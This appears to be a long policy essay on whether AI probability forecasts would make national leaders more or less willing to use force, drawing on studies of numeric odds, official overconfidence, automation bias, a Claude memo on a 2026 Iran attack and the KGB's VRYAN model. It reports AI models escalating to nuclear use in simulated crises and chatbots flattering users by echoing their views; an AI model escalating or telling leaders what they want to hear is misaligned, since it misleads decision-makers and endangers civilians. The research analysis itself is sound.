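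The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the views of 111 practitioners and experts, gathered between April and July 2026. Of these, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President. The respondents ranked decision support and cyber defense among the largest military opportunities for AI, and 87 percent said it could turn scattered public data into usable insight. Their top military concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, and 54 percent expected it to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. For nuclear command and control, 62 percent put automation bias under time pressure among the main risks.

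These opinions are about AI in general and do not show how many respondents had ever used an AI forecast. The sample included former officials and academics, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy or strategy, so the results may not reflect the views of ordinary analysts.

None of this shows that a head of government has had an AI forecast when deciding whether to use force, but it is not good evidence that none has. The public learned of Obama's percentages because his advisers talked to journalists after a success. General Gray's figure of three in ten for the Bay of Pigs came out about fifteen years later. If an aide had asked a chatbot a question during a crisis in 2026, there might be no public trace of it yet. The aide would not need an officially adopted system, because a commercial one can produce a plausible memo with odds in a few minutes.

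### Asking Claude about a war that had already begun

Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict and famine, tried this after the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president about the risks of joining such an attack. The attack would begin with the killing of Iran's supreme leader. He told Claude to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. About four minutes later he had a memo with four scenarios:

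| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15 percent |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50 percent |
| Stalemate, with hardliners strengthened | 35–45 percent |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Near zero |

The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before the military situation was clear. It also warned that American and Israeli aims would diverge, and suggested alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage. If only a rapid collapse counted as success, then under the threshold formula, attacking would be justified only if the gain were at least six to nine times the loss, which would have been useful for a president to know. De Waal checked that every source the memo cited was from 26 February or earlier.

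The check is not enough, because a model may use what it learned about the war in training without citing a source. De Waal does not name the version of Claude he used, so readers cannot tell when its training ended. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem.

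Researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared their accuracy on questions whose answers they could have learned in training with their accuracy on questions whose answers they could not have. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups. It closed only 48 percent of the gap, and only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

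The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also gave two models the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past the events, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before them, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Hindsight could also have entered through de Waal's question. He asked about an attack on Iran because he knew that one had taken place, but an adviser writing on 26 February would have had to consider several possible operations and the chance that the supreme leader would survive the opening strikes. The odds are also hard to score because the scenarios overlap. A prolonged regional war could end in a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners, and Claude's defenders could then count either scenario as a success.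 The same memo with a verifiable date of 26 February and scenarios that did not overlap would have been far better evidence, though still only one case.

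## Do forecasts make leaders more willing to use force?

In the World Peace Foundation's test, Claude put the chance of a rapid collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 percent. Odds that low might discourage a president from using force. Critics worry that numerical odds have the opposite effect, because a number can make a guess look like a measurement, and leaders act more readily when they think the evidence is solid. Three researchers have tested for this effect in military officers and officials, using odds from human analysts. There seems to be no comparable test of a head of government reading an AI forecast.

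### Testing words against numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave 1,857 people hypothetical decisions about the use of force. In one, the Islamic State holds three American aid workers, and intelligence has traced them to a compound in Manbij, Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, Special Forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead of those words. The briefing also gave the odds of harm to American soldiers ("even chance" or 50 percent) and to civilians ("unlikely" or 35 percent). It warned that the Islamic State would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed.

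The other scenarios were a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each had versions with good, moderate and poor odds. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

The officials were students at two American military colleges, mostly US officers at or just below the rank of colonel, along with some foreign officers and civilians from intelligence and other agencies. The table shows how support for acting changed when the odds were given as numbers instead of words.

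| Who took part | All scenarios | Hostage rescue with middling odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 members of the American public | −0.45 | −0.98 |
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10 | −0.92 |
| 199 officials at Air University | Read only the hostage rescue | −0.81 |

At Air University, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52. Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so officials on average still leaned toward the raid. At the National War College, support fell by 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.2.

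The two groups of officials read different scenarios, which explains most of their apparent disagreement. The Air University group read only the hostage rescue with middling odds, where numbers had their largest effect. The War College officials' support for that rescue fell by about as much as everyone else's, while their support for the drone strike and the military aid barely changed. Numbers therefore made officials warier of that rescue, but there is little sign that they affected officials' views of the other operations.

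Friedman and colleagues turned the critics' worry into three predictions. Numbers might raise support for acting. They might exaggerate what the odds implied, so that good plans looked better and bad plans worse. Or they might make the evidence seem complete, so that people saw less reason to wait. The results supported none of these predictions. Among the public, numbers lowered support by 0.39 when the odds were poor and by 0.75 when they were middling, and did not raise it when the odds were good. Support for waiting rose, from 3.14 to 4.11 among the Air University officials.

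Participants also generally opposed plans with poor odds and supported plans with good ones, so a forecast can raise or lower support for a plan.

### Did the words just sound better?

Friedman and colleagues do not establish why numbers made people more cautious. Participants may have weighed the risks more carefully, or they may simply have been reluctant to base a decision on numbers. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because participants who saw numbers felt, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

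The words may also have sounded more favorable than the numbers they stood for. The paper cites an older review that found people usually take "likely" to mean 69 percent, "very likely" 85 percent and "unlikely" 16 percent. Interpreted that way, the verbal forecast gave the raid a 59 percent chance of bringing the hostages home (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16 percent chance of hurting civilians. The numerical forecast gave 52 percent (0.65 × 0.80) and 35 percent. Participants who read words also saw a scale of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain", which should have reduced the difference but may not have removed it.

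If this is right, numbers lower support for action when words made the odds sound too good, as "a fair chance" did at the Bay of Pigs. They could also raise support for acting against a danger that words made sound small, such as a 30 percent chance of attack that analysts describe as "probably not".

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that numbers by themselves make people reckless. It is weaker evidence about presidents, who face real consequences and can question their advisers. The analysts in the hostage scenario also warned that their judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, and a percentage on a screen may come without that warning.

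None of the odds came from a machine, either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst, but the task was identifying a military target. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. It found some evidence that the cadets' trust in AI was better matched to its strengths and risks than the public's was, but it could not prove that their training was the reason.

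Presidents may also differ from one another. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that leaders who think flexibly and in probabilities will treat a machine's advice differently from leaders who stick to a doctrine. If that is right, and it is plausible, the average response of hundreds of officers would be a poor guide to how any one president would respond.

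### "10 percent increase?"

In early 1975, Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, asked for odds of war and then largely ignored them. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was trying to broker an agreement between Egypt and Israel, and the CIA warned that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Allon doubted this and wanted his own analysis. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes the analysis he received from Zvi Lanir, who ran a research center in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment.

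They arranged interviews of about three hours each with 19 people, including intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff. The experts estimated how likely 22 events were before the end of the year under each of five outcomes of the talks. The outcomes were success and four kinds of failure that differed in who got the blame. The events included war with Syria, a new regime in Jordan and American recognition of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The final report was under 2,000 words long. The experts thought the main harm from failure would be a higher chance of war, though they still did not consider war very likely.

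Allon and his director-general paid little attention to the figures. When the director-general saw how much failure would raise the chance of war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." The 1973 war had killed more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers, so adding ten percentage points to the chance of another war like it means about 230 more expected deaths. Allon called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report useful because a few of its judgments surprised him and made him think harder.

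Decades later, Lanir and Kahneman found a serious flaw in the estimates. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a new regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. Yet they would surely have agreed that a war could bring down a fragile government. They had been asked how likely each event was if the talks failed, but they had judged whether the failure would directly cause it. AI systems are still weak at forecasts that depend on a decision, which are the kind a president considering an attack needs.

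This was one episode, described by the men who designed the exercise, and Israel was deciding what to concede, not whether to attack. Still, it suggests that giving a leader a number may have less effect than either supporters or critics of the practice expect.

President Trump's decision to attack Iran in 2026 suggests the same about warnings given in words. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, told him an attack could lead Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz and that killing the supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power. Several other senior officials advised against the attack. Trump sided with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had repeatedly said they could handle any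 complications. The account relies on unnamed officials and mentions no odds.

Claude's memo made much the same predictions as Gabbard did, so Trump would have learned little from it. The low odds of a quick collapse might have been harder to dismiss, but he could also have accepted them and still trusted the military to cope.

### When better odds mean more force

AI could also change leaders' decisions by making forecasts more accurate. Suppose a president faces 100 crises, each with a possible military operation. A success gains 60 points and a failure loses 40, so the threshold for acting is a 40 percent chance of success. A crude but well-calibrated forecast gives every operation the same odds, while a sharper one, also well calibrated, separates the promising operations from the poor ones.

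| | Average chance of success 30 percent | Average chance of success 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations ordered with the crude forecast | 0 | 100 |
| What the sharper forecast shows | 40 crises at 60 percent, 60 at 10 percent | 50 crises at 80 percent, 50 at 20 percent |
| Operations ordered with the sharper forecast | 40 | 50 |
| Failures, crude and then sharper | 0, then 16 | 50, then 10 |
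| Average gain per crisis, crude and then sharper | 0, then 8 | 10, then 20 |

Better forecasts benefit the president in both columns, but they increase the use of force in one and reduce it in the other. The left column also includes 16 failures that would not have happened without the better forecasts, though each decision was sound.

We can only guess which column is closer to reality. Governments pass up nearly all their opportunities to attack, which suggests that the typical opportunity falls below the threshold. If so, better forecasts would mostly reveal exceptions worth taking, and leaders would use force more. But plans that reach a president usually have a sponsor who believes in them, as the Cuban invasion did, and sponsors tend to be optimistic. For those plans, an accurate outside forecast would more often be a reason to stop.

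The formula also includes only what the leader values. If a dictator values a neighbor's territory highly and cares little about casualties, more accurate forecasts will help the dictator choose wars that succeed. Such forecasts may benefit the government that has them and harm its neighbors.

### Would faster forecasts rush the decision?

AI could make war more attractive even without forecasting its outcome. The US military used an AI-enabled system called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and about 13,000 in the first month. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that there was still no clear victory nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

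In terms of the formula, they had treated the number of targets destroyed as evidence about the chance of success. Feldstein's view is an informed opinion about AI for targeting, and it is more relevant to why leaders might continue a war than to why Trump started this one, since he gave the order before the first strikes.

A system that updates its odds every few minutes could also make leaders feel they must keep up. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some evidence of how deadlines affect AI models playing leaders, though not people. Three models played 21 simulated crises between rival nuclear powers, choosing actions on a scale that rose to 1,000 for full nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's most extreme actions was 175, a level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it was 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet 4's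 median was around 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain some of the difference. None of the models ever made a concession, even a minimal one, although the list of actions included eight.

The models' forecasts also got worse when they mattered most. In open-ended games, the models had been fairly good at predicting each other's moves. In one game with a deadline, Gemini 3 Flash predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. A forecast based on an opponent's past restraint can be badly wrong in a crisis, when the opponent has new reasons to act.

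Faster forecasts could also give leaders more time to think. Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* mentions a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which the leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson worries about this delay because commanders may need to act quickly, but it would often be good for a president deciding whether to start a war.

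The danger is greater in what Erskine and Miller call automated self-defense, where a system can respond to an attack without waiting for a leader. A forecast presented to a president does not force anyone to hurry, but hurried advisers may use it to argue for acting quickly.

### Asking until the answer suits

A president who dislikes an adviser's estimate can ask someone else, but there are only so many advisers, and they remember what they said. An aide can ask an AI system the same question 50 times in an afternoon and print only the answer the president wants.

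A model's answers to the same question often vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 151 scenarios written by experts. Each model chose from lists of options and answered every prompt five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and a milder option at least once.

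Suppose a system recommends a strike one time in five. An aide who asks once will probably get a recommendation against it, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer in favor. Asking ten times raises the chance to 89 percent.

The same trick works with odds. Imagine that a system's estimates of a raid's success average 35 percent and typically vary by about five points either way. The president's threshold is 40 percent, so the average is a reason not to act. But the highest of ten estimates will usually be about 43 percent, which is above the threshold. AI forecasters get better results by averaging many runs, so the same ten estimates could give the president a better forecast if the aide reports the average, or a misleading one if the aide reports the highest.

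The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options significantly more often, and none chose them significantly less often. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. An aide could cause this effect without being dishonest, since someone who believes the country's survival is at stake will naturally say so in the question.

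### Do the models lean toward war?

An AI adviser may also be biased for or against using force. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a leader and rate from 0 to 100 whether to launch an invasion or other military intervention. The five scenarios included ones resembling the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In each, Chupilkin varied seven facts, such as the chance of a quick victory and the expected number of deaths. This produced 640 versions, and the model answered each one 100 times.

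The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the score.

| Change in the briefing | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Public support for the war rises from 25 to 65 percent | +26 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from at most 30 to at least 70 percent | +23 |
| International condemnation becomes universal | −9 |
| Expected deaths among the invader's troops rise from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 | −8 |
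| Expected economic loss rises from at most 2 to at least 5 percent of GDP | −7 |
| Expected civilian deaths rise from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 | −6 |

A higher chance of victory mattered about three times as much as at least 9,000 more soldiers dying. If an optimistic general estimated that chance, the model's advice would reflect the general's optimism.

Chupilkin stresses that other models showed similar patterns, but their average scores were very different. On the scenario resembling Ukraine, GPT-4o averaged 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39. A better chance of victory slightly lowered the Claude model's score, which is hard to explain. All these models are long out of date, so the specific scores matter less than the finding that a government's choice of AI company could change the advice it gets.

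A separate benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tested AI models on 400 scenarios. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some models recommended escalation markedly more often than others. All the models were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. But they strongly favored cooperation on other diplomatic questions.

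The newer study by Jensen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier one, found a different pattern on nuclear questions. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 10 percent of answers when advising the United States, the lowest rate of any country, and in 31 percent when advising North Korea. Almost all of these answers were threats. The rate also varied by model, from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

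Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The study also had no human experts answer the same questions, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise.

War games that include people give mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, it showed that models can be more aggressive than experts. In a Taiwan game at George Mason University, the human team threatened force and launched cyberattacks while the AI recommended more defensive moves, according to NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024).

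Users can also adjust a model's leanings, at least in part. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues for aligning these models with a country's national security goals, including control of escalation. This is sensible, but a government could use similar methods to get bolder advice.

All these tests measure what models choose, not the odds they give. A model could estimate a raid's chance of success accurately and still recommend too many raids. A president who asks only for the odds, and judges how much success and failure matter without the model's help, avoids much of the problem, but any leaning in the model could still affect which plans it suggests and which dangers it mentions.

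### Could a forecast create the crisis it predicts?

Johnson makes the broadest argument that AI forecasts could push nuclear powers toward war. He focuses on generative AI that produces detailed scenarios of what an enemy may do, and describes three ways it could make a crisis less stable.

One risk is that unlikely disasters come to seem normal. If a system repeatedly generates scenarios in which China answers an American naval move with nuclear weapons, planners may come to expect that response. The evidence offered for this is mostly research on how people misjudge probability, along with simulations in which AI models escalated repeatedly. Neither shows that planners who read such scenarios change their plans. The scenarios could also help planners consider threats they would otherwise miss. The 9/11 Commission blamed the failure to prevent the attacks partly on a lack of imagination.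 Attaching odds to each scenario would help, because planners are less likely to mistake a scenario for a prediction if it is labeled 2 percent likely than if it is a vivid story without a number.

Johnson also fears that an AI system will treat an ambiguous act as proof of hostile intent. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognized the restraint. He thinks an AI system might have classified the strike simply as aggression. He may be right, but he does not report testing a system on it. In Payne's games, the models sometimes made the opposite mistake and took an opponent's restraint as a sign that it would not strike. There is therefore better evidence that AI can misread an enemy's intentions than that it will usually see too much hostility. People make both mistakes too. Israel underestimated the threat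 of attack in 1973, and the United States overestimated the threat from Iraq's weapons.

His third concern is a feedback loop between two countries' systems. He illustrates it with a story set in 2028, which he wrote with help from language models. An American system estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours, and American forces go on alert. China's system interprets the alert as preparation for an attack and estimates a 91 percent chance of an American strike. China mobilizes its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 percent.

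The American system in this story treats China's mobilization as strong evidence of a planned attack, but it is weak evidence, because China would probably mobilize after an American alert even if it were only defending itself. Suppose the chance of mobilizing is 90 percent if China intends to strike and 80 percent if it does not. The estimated chance that China is planning an attack should then rise from 82 percent to about 84. An estimate of 95 percent would be justified only if an attacker were about four times as likely to mobilize as a defender.

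Governments fell into spirals like this long before AI. A well-built system could warn a president that the other side was reacting to the president's own alert, but AI could also make the same error faster and present it with more authority. A story cannot show which is more likely. Johnson accepts that AI could support restraint under the right conditions, and he recommends war games that pit people and AI systems against each other. If each side in such a game relied on its own forecasting system, researchers could see whether each side's estimate raises the other's.

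## Would AI forecasts make leaders less overconfident?

People are overconfident when they express more certainty than their record justifies. The officials who advise leaders on war are often badly overconfident, and a well-calibrated AI forecast could correct them. But it would help only if the officials and the leader paid attention when it disagreed with them. Leaders who heed only the forecasts they already agree with could become more overconfident.

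### How overconfident are national security officials?

For a study published in 2025, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. They were students at four military colleges, which officers normally attend on the way to becoming colonels. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about existing facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

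Statements that the officials called 90 percent likely were true 58 percent of the time, and those they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.25, and 68 percent of the officials did worse.

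The officials had relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had made all their estimates less certain.

Errors of this size could easily change a decision about force. For example, suppose a raid that could widen into a war would gain 60 points if it succeeded and lose 140 if it failed, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of success is above 70 percent. A president who believes an adviser's estimate of 90 percent expects to gain 40 points by going ahead. If the true chance is 58 percent, the expected result is a loss of 24.

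The officials also tended to favor whatever possibility the survey asked about. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110. A staff that asks only "How likely is the raid to succeed?" may therefore get too high a figure. An aide could ask an AI system both how likely success is and how likely failure is, and distrust the answers if they do not add up to 100.

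These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites a review of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident on the whole. Formal analysis may therefore remove much of the overconfidence, but leaders do not always wait for it. Friedman gives the example of the Bush administration, which assumed without much study that American forces could easily stabilize Iraq after toppling Saddam Hussein.

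Friedman had some officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading a text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. These officials' average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from making less certain estimates. They still did worse on average than someone who always said 50 percent. They also took the survey immediately after reading the text, so the study cannot show whether the lesson lasts.

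### Making estimates in numbers

A government that wants to compare its advisers with an AI system will need numerical estimates from both. In a 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues, people who read odds as numbers became more cautious about using force. The results were less encouraging in the study's second experiment, which tested people who make estimates. The researchers asked 208 officials at the National War College 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. About half of the officials answered in percentages, and the rest chose from a fixed list of seven phrases.

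The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. They were also more certain, with estimates an average of 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for the others. One possible reason is that an official who is nearly sure of something starts at 100 percent and comes down only to 95. Someone choosing a phrase might settle on "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80 percent under American intelligence standards.

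The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap. When Friedman and colleagues left out the worst quarter of the officials, the gap fell from 14 to 5 percent, and among the better half it was too small to distinguish from chance. Its size also depends on the method used to turn phrases into numbers for scoring, and other methods give 6 to 11 percent.

Expressing forecasts in words instead of numbers would not solve the problem of overconfidence. In Friedman's 2025 study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. A better response is to identify weak forecasters and train them or rely on them less, which is possible only if they state numbers.

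### Combining an adviser's estimate with a better one

Suppose an adviser tells the president that a plan has a 90 percent chance of success, and an AI system with a good record forecasts 55 percent. The president will go ahead only if the chance is at least 70 percent. The obvious compromise is the midpoint, 72.5 percent, which is just enough.

That compromise keeps half of the adviser's overconfidence. If the adviser is like the officials in Friedman's study, the adviser's 90 percent claims are true about 58 percent of the time. Averaging 58 with the machine's 55 gives 56.5 percent, well below the threshold. The president should therefore correct the adviser's figure before combining it with the machine's.

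Friedman advises treating outcomes that seem likely as closer to 60 percent than to 90. This is a sensible default when nobody knows an adviser's record, but it is unfair to advisers whose records justify their confidence. The same caution applies to AI systems, which have little record on secret raids, so a president would have less reason to trust the 55 percent there.

### Do people listen to a machine?

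People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject its advice when they should have followed it (algorithm aversion), and both errors have killed people. Two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 killed three people, partly because the automated tracking and identification failed and operators habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*.

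Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer, though in some rounds they received no advice.

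Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Since the advice should have contradicted about half of their first answers, they probably switched in nearly half of the cases where the adviser disagreed with them.

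Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people who knew a little and 16 percent for those who knew the most. They argue that a little knowledge makes people trust AI without understanding its limits. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, so these rates alone cannot show who trusts AI too much, but another result supports their explanation. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, changes made after AI advice were right about half the time for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70 percent of the time for those who knew most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

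In 2025, cadets in the West Point study did the same task. The study compared them with people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. To separate good advice-taking from bad, it examined the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, all rounds | 23 percent | 14 percent |
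| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, estimated | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1 percent | 44.4 percent |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the machine. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public, and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. But this difference in errors remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

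The bottom row probably makes people look far more stubborn than they were. The study counted 516 rounds for the cadets, about the number of easier rounds in which they had an AI adviser, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it would count as having rejected good advice. The study is useful evidence on automation bias but weak evidence on algorithm aversion.

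### What carries over to a president

Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that fairly junior personnel, not people in the White House, identify aircraft. A president deciding on a raid has days instead of seconds, can question the forecast, and has advisers who will argue with it. That should make blind acceptance less likely. But the president also has more time to think of reasons to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

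People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for people who had got none right. This link between self-confidence and resistance to AI advice may well carry over to leaders. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders who have gained and kept power come to trust their instincts over abstract data. If so, presidents may be more prone to algorithm aversion than the people in these experiments. Their aides, who are short of time and may know a little about AI, seem more likely to trust AI too much.

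Both errors are also harder to recognize when the advice is a probability. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so a wrong identification is obvious afterward, but a 40 percent forecast is consistent with both success and failure. One would have to compare how far the president moved toward the forecast with the system's record. Suppose a president starts at 80 percent and receives a forecast of 40. If the system has an excellent record on similar questions, moving only to 78 shows algorithm aversion. If it has no such record, dropping straight to 40 because of the forecast shows automation bias.

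Better forecasts could make the second error more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier research that found people followed more bad advice from a machine that was consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varied. White House staff who have seen an AI system forecast a hundred elections well might stop checking its forecasts and miss a bad one about a war.

### How a forecast can make a leader more overconfident

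Suppose a president thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of working and consults a system that answers yes or no and is right 70 percent of the time. The president should raise the estimate to 78 percent if the system answers yes and lower it to 39 percent if it answers no. The system will answer yes in 54 percent of such cases, so over many plans the president's average estimate stays at 60 percent.

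Suppose the president accepts every yes and finds a reason to dismiss every no. The president's average estimate rises to 70 percent, although the plans are no better. With a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the average rises to 79 percent. A more accurate system makes this president more overconfident because each yes justifies a larger increase in the estimate, while each no is still ignored.

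The system's forecasts may also be biased toward what the leader already expects. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on users' ratings and people like being agreed with. An aide who writes that the president expects the enemy government to collapse, and then asks how likely that is, may get a higher figure than one who leaves out the president's view. It is unclear how strong this effect is in specialized forecasting systems, which search for evidence and average many answers. Averaging would not remove it if every answer were a response to the same leading question.

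Human flattery has the same effect, and McDermott thinks it is worst around authoritarian leaders, who choose advisers for loyalty and rarely hear that they are wrong, so their overconfidence keeps growing. An AI system has no job to lose, so it could in principle give a dictator odds that generals would be afraid to mention. But loyal aides would still write the question and decide whether to pass on the answer.

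A third danger arises when all the advisers use the same model. Suppose four advisers each tell the president there is a 70 percent chance that an enemy is preparing to attack. If each started from even odds and found separate evidence, the president should multiply the four advisers' odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives a probability of about 97 percent. If all four took the figure from the same AI system, the probability should stay at 70 percent. The president might be unable to tell which had happened.

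Obama knew that his advisers disagreed about whether bin Laden was in the compound, because their estimates ran from 40 to 95 percent. If they had all consulted one model first, they might have given estimates between 60 and 70 percent, and he could easily have mistaken the narrow range for agreement among independent experts.

Brenner (2026), a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, expects rival AI systems within a government to disagree, and warns in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that a consensus among them would make surprise more likely. This seems right if the systems agree because they learned from the same historical records. According to Brenner, American spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days during the Cuban missile crisis, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, reasoning that the Soviet Union had never done anything like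 that before. Several AI systems trained on the same history could all make that mistake.

### The Soviet computer that measured danger

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret US government review partly declassified in 2015, describes a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed to warn of war. The KGB started using the model in 1979 and called it VRYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB told the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, that it could not properly assess the balance with the United States without such a model.

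The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data about military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It set American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale:

| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Dangerously inferior |

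The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage of the review also refers to a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of such a drop. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made any plans based on it.

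A VRYAN score of 45 measured Soviet power relative to American power, not the probability of an attack. The KGB inferred the danger of attack from the score by assuming that the United States might strike if it became strong enough, but the calculation did not test that assumption. A decline in the Soviet economy could lower the score even if American intentions had not changed.

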